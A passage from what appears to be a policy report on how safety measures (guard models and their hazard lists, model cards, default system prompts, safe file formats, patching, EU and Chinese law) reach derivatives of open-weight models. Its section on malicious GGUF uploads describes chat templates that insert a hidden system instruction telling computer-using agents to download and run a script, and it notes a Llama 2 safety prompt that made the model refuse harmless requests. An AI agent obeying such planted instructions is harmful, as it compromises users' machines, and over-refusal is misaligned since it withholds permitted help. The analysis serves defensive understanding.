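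But the training labels matter as much as the definition. Alibaba had several Qwen models vote on how to label examples, using a small set labelled by people as a reference. If those models labelled a true account of the Tiananmen killings as false, Qwen3Guard could have learned to do the same. Researchers could test this by giving it equally accurate statements about China and other countries and comparing how often it flags each group.

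Guard models made for use in China are much more explicit about politics. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one from the Chinese security company Sangfor, with ten categories that reflect local legal requirements. The first two are subversion of state power and endangering national security. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another, with 31 categories in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values". A technical standard for public AI services, issued by a Chinese standards committee in 2024, has the same five groups and the same number of categories.

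Yu and colleagues built CHILLGuard because they thought existing guard models did not fit Chinese rules and culture. On their own test, it scored 89.8 out of 100 on F1, which falls with both missed hazards and false alarms. The strict setting of Qwen3Guard scored about 77.4. The test favours CHILLGuard because its training examples came from the same process. Still, the gap is some evidence that Alibaba did not simply export the list it would need in China.

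Researchers already use Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to measure the safety of other developers' models. *SalamahBench* (2026) used it to evaluate Arabic models, and *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) used it to judge answers from medical ones. Alibaba's categories therefore help determine which answers count as unsafe in this research. Alibaba also reports that training chatbots on Qwen3Guard's judgements makes them safer. Such training could build behaviour based on these categories into another model's weights.

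A second Chinese list comes from S-Eval, a safety test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes another Alibaba guard model, adopted S-Eval's 28 categories to avoid the biases of a new list. Several researchers worked on both projects, so this was hardly an independent endorsement. *ConsisGuard* (2026) also uses the S-Eval list.

Guard models with different base models can use the same list of hazards. PolyGuard is built on Qwen, but its instructions list the same 14 hazards as Llama Guard's. Operators can also change the default lists of YuFeng-XGuard and of the model in *SingGuard* (2026), whose defaults include politically sensitive content.

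OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in list of categories. Its users write a policy, and the model judges each text against it. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which tests guard models on the languages of Singapore, had to match other tools' categories to its own list but could give that list directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. However, OpenAI says that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that a guard trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

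Older guard models are harder to redirect because they learned their categories in training. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested some of them on hazards that concern banks. Llama Guard scored 0 out of 1 at identifying disclosures of confidential information, and an extended version scored 0.02. ShieldGemma improved from 0 to 0.15. A bank that adopts either model therefore gets categories that mostly suit a general-purpose chatbot.

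### Model cards, use policies and default prompts

A *model card* is a document that describes how a developer trained a model, what the model is for and where it performs badly. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derivative models tend to have shorter cards than their base models, and that these cards tend to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

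Copying the original model card in full wouldn't solve the problem, because its safety results may no longer be true after fine-tuning. The maker of a derivative needs to run new tests, and a card made from a template is not evidence that anyone ran them.

Acceptable-use policies have even less influence on derivatives, because the licence terms that carry them are usually missing by the time a model reaches an application's users. A hosting platform's rules can cover more models because they apply to every upload, whatever its licence. Hugging Face, for example, prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code.

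Hugging Face enforces this policy unevenly, as Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In July 2026, the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. In early October, it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for "offensive cyber". It left up other models that their makers advertised for similar purposes, and it did not answer questions about the difference.

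The policy covers what a model is designed to do, and removing refusals doesn't prove that someone designed it for attacks. An uploader might keep a model online by describing it more vaguely, without changing how it works. The policy is therefore better at discouraging people from openly advertising dangerous models than at keeping safeguards in place.

Developers can also recommend a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that GGUF files can contain system instructions and chat templates as well as weights. A user who downloads such a file may therefore get a safety instruction without knowing it.

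Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% in GGUF format. Only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates, so most of the rest presumably reused existing ones. A change to a popular template could therefore spread widely. In Pillar Security's tests on seven models, a safer template and system prompt together improved refusals of jailbreak prompts by an average of 12.5% without making ordinary answers worse.

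Defaults can spread even when they work badly. Meta released Llama 2 with a long system prompt about safety. A few weeks later, it recommended removing the prompt because it made the model refuse harmless requests. Any program with the old prompt built in would have kept using it until someone changed the code.

### File formats and malicious copies

Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can store instructions as well as data, so they can run programs on a user's computer when opened. InstaTunnel's blog post *Model Weight "Mirror Squatting"* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024. One of them gave an attacker control of the computer that opened it.

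Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a safer format that stores weights without any code. Its Transformers library now saves models in this format by default, so people can adopt it without making a decision or doing extra work. A safety practice spreads much more easily this way than by asking every user to install a guard model.

A safe weights format doesn't protect users from the other files in a download. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found a fake Llama model in November 2026 that put malicious code in separate Python files. The code ran if a user chose to trust the repository's own programs. Hugging Face showed no warning for a second model from the same account, although it disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day.

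GGUF files can carry hidden programs and misleading instructions. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. That count includes repeat downloads and downloads by people who never ran the malicious code, so there were probably fewer victims than the title suggests.

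An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models. Each contained a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely, hidden after the last block of weights in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The program did nothing by itself. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that each answer would begin with a command to extract and start the program, hoping that users would run the command.

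The other three models targeted AI agents that can operate a computer. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it. The user would not see this instruction in the chat window.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models for home computers, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the match using the file's digital fingerprint. At least four of the five models on Hugging Face had names advertising that they were uncensored. People who want a model without refusals usually have to get it from someone other than its developer, which exposes them to this kind of attack.

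One count found five malicious models in 3.27 million, but other counts are much higher. A company that scans models for Hugging Face had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues by April 2025, according to InstaTunnel, and The Next Web (2026) reported hundreds of malicious models across Hugging Face and another site. These figures can't show how common malicious models are, because one model can have several issues and a suspicious feature may be harmless.

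### Fixing copies that nobody paid for

Software companies face a similar problem when they find a security flaw in a program that many people have copied. They can give the patch to everyone or only to paying customers. August and Tunca (2008) compared these policies in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, and Lahiri later studied whether sellers should support illegal copies. Patching every copy makes attacks less likely to spread, but it also makes free copies more attractive.

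In the earlier two-group example, where a copy was worth 20% as much as the original, the seller could charge 1.6. If a patch raised the copy's value to 30% of the original's, the price would fall to 1.4. The seller should share the patch only if leaving pirates unpatched would reduce what customers are willing to pay by more than 0.2 each.

August and Tunca found that sharing patches with everyone is the most profitable policy if they cost users little enough to install. Withholding them from pirates can be more profitable when security risks are high and enforcement is weak, because some pirates will then pay for the software to avoid attacks.

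Once a developer publishes a corrected model under a permissive license, it can't limit the fix to its customers. It also can't install the fix on other people's computers. Microsoft could send updates to machines with pirated copies of Windows 7, but a weights file can't connect to its developer's servers.

The fix may also have to pass through several people before it reaches a user. Suppose Alibaba corrects a fault in a Qwen model. Someone who fine-tuned the old version must retrain, a volunteer must compress the result, an app's developer must switch to the new file, and the user must update the app. If 70% of people act at each step, only 24% of users will get the fix.

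The developer also has less commercial reason to fix unpaid copies. An infected Windows computer can attack a paying customer's machine, but a chatbot that helps a fraudster doesn't damage anyone else's copy of the model. The harm falls on the fraudster's victims, many of whom may never have dealt with the developer. The developer might still want to protect its reputation, but it can't make users install the fix, and someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals won't install a version that restores them.

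A host can replace a model for all its customers at once, which makes faults much easier to fix. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a host, so a fault in it may be easier to correct than one in a small model on thousands of home computers.

Leaked weights can be especially hard to support because they may come without a model card, a use policy or even the developer's name. At first, people who downloaded Miqu had to guess that it came from Mistral, so they couldn't look up its known weaknesses. A developer could publish safety advice or a corrected version after a leak, but this might make the leaked model more attractive, much as patches do for pirated software.

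### When the law sets the rules

Governments can require safety practices that developers wouldn't adopt voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training data. Qiu and colleagues describe an exemption for some open-source models, so a permissive license can help a model spread while reducing the information its developer must supply.

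Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but the threshold is very high. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set it at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train that model on roughly 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. The firm in the earlier example trained its adapter on 60 million tokens, about one 80,000th of that.

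If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original developer used, the guidelines provide a fixed threshold. Even a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. These rules make sense for a small firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer complaints, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, because light fine-tuning can seriously weaken refusals. A company that uses a derivative in a product may have other duties under the Act, depending on what the product does.

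Chinese rules from 2023 restrict what public AI services may generate, and Yu and colleagues used them in designing CHILLGuard's categories. Since September 2025, services have also had to put a visible label on some AI-generated content and include identifying information in generated files, which users don't normally see.

A European company that runs Qwen on its own servers would have to add such labels with its own software, but any political restrictions come with the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse an otherwise identical request if it concerned China, though it couldn't establish whether Chinese regulation was the cause.

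Laws can continue to apply when a developer's models lose popularity. If Meta and Alibaba both offer general-purpose models in the EU, both have duties under EU law, whether users choose Llama or Qwen. Enforcing those duties against someone who anonymously uploads a leaked model would be much harder.
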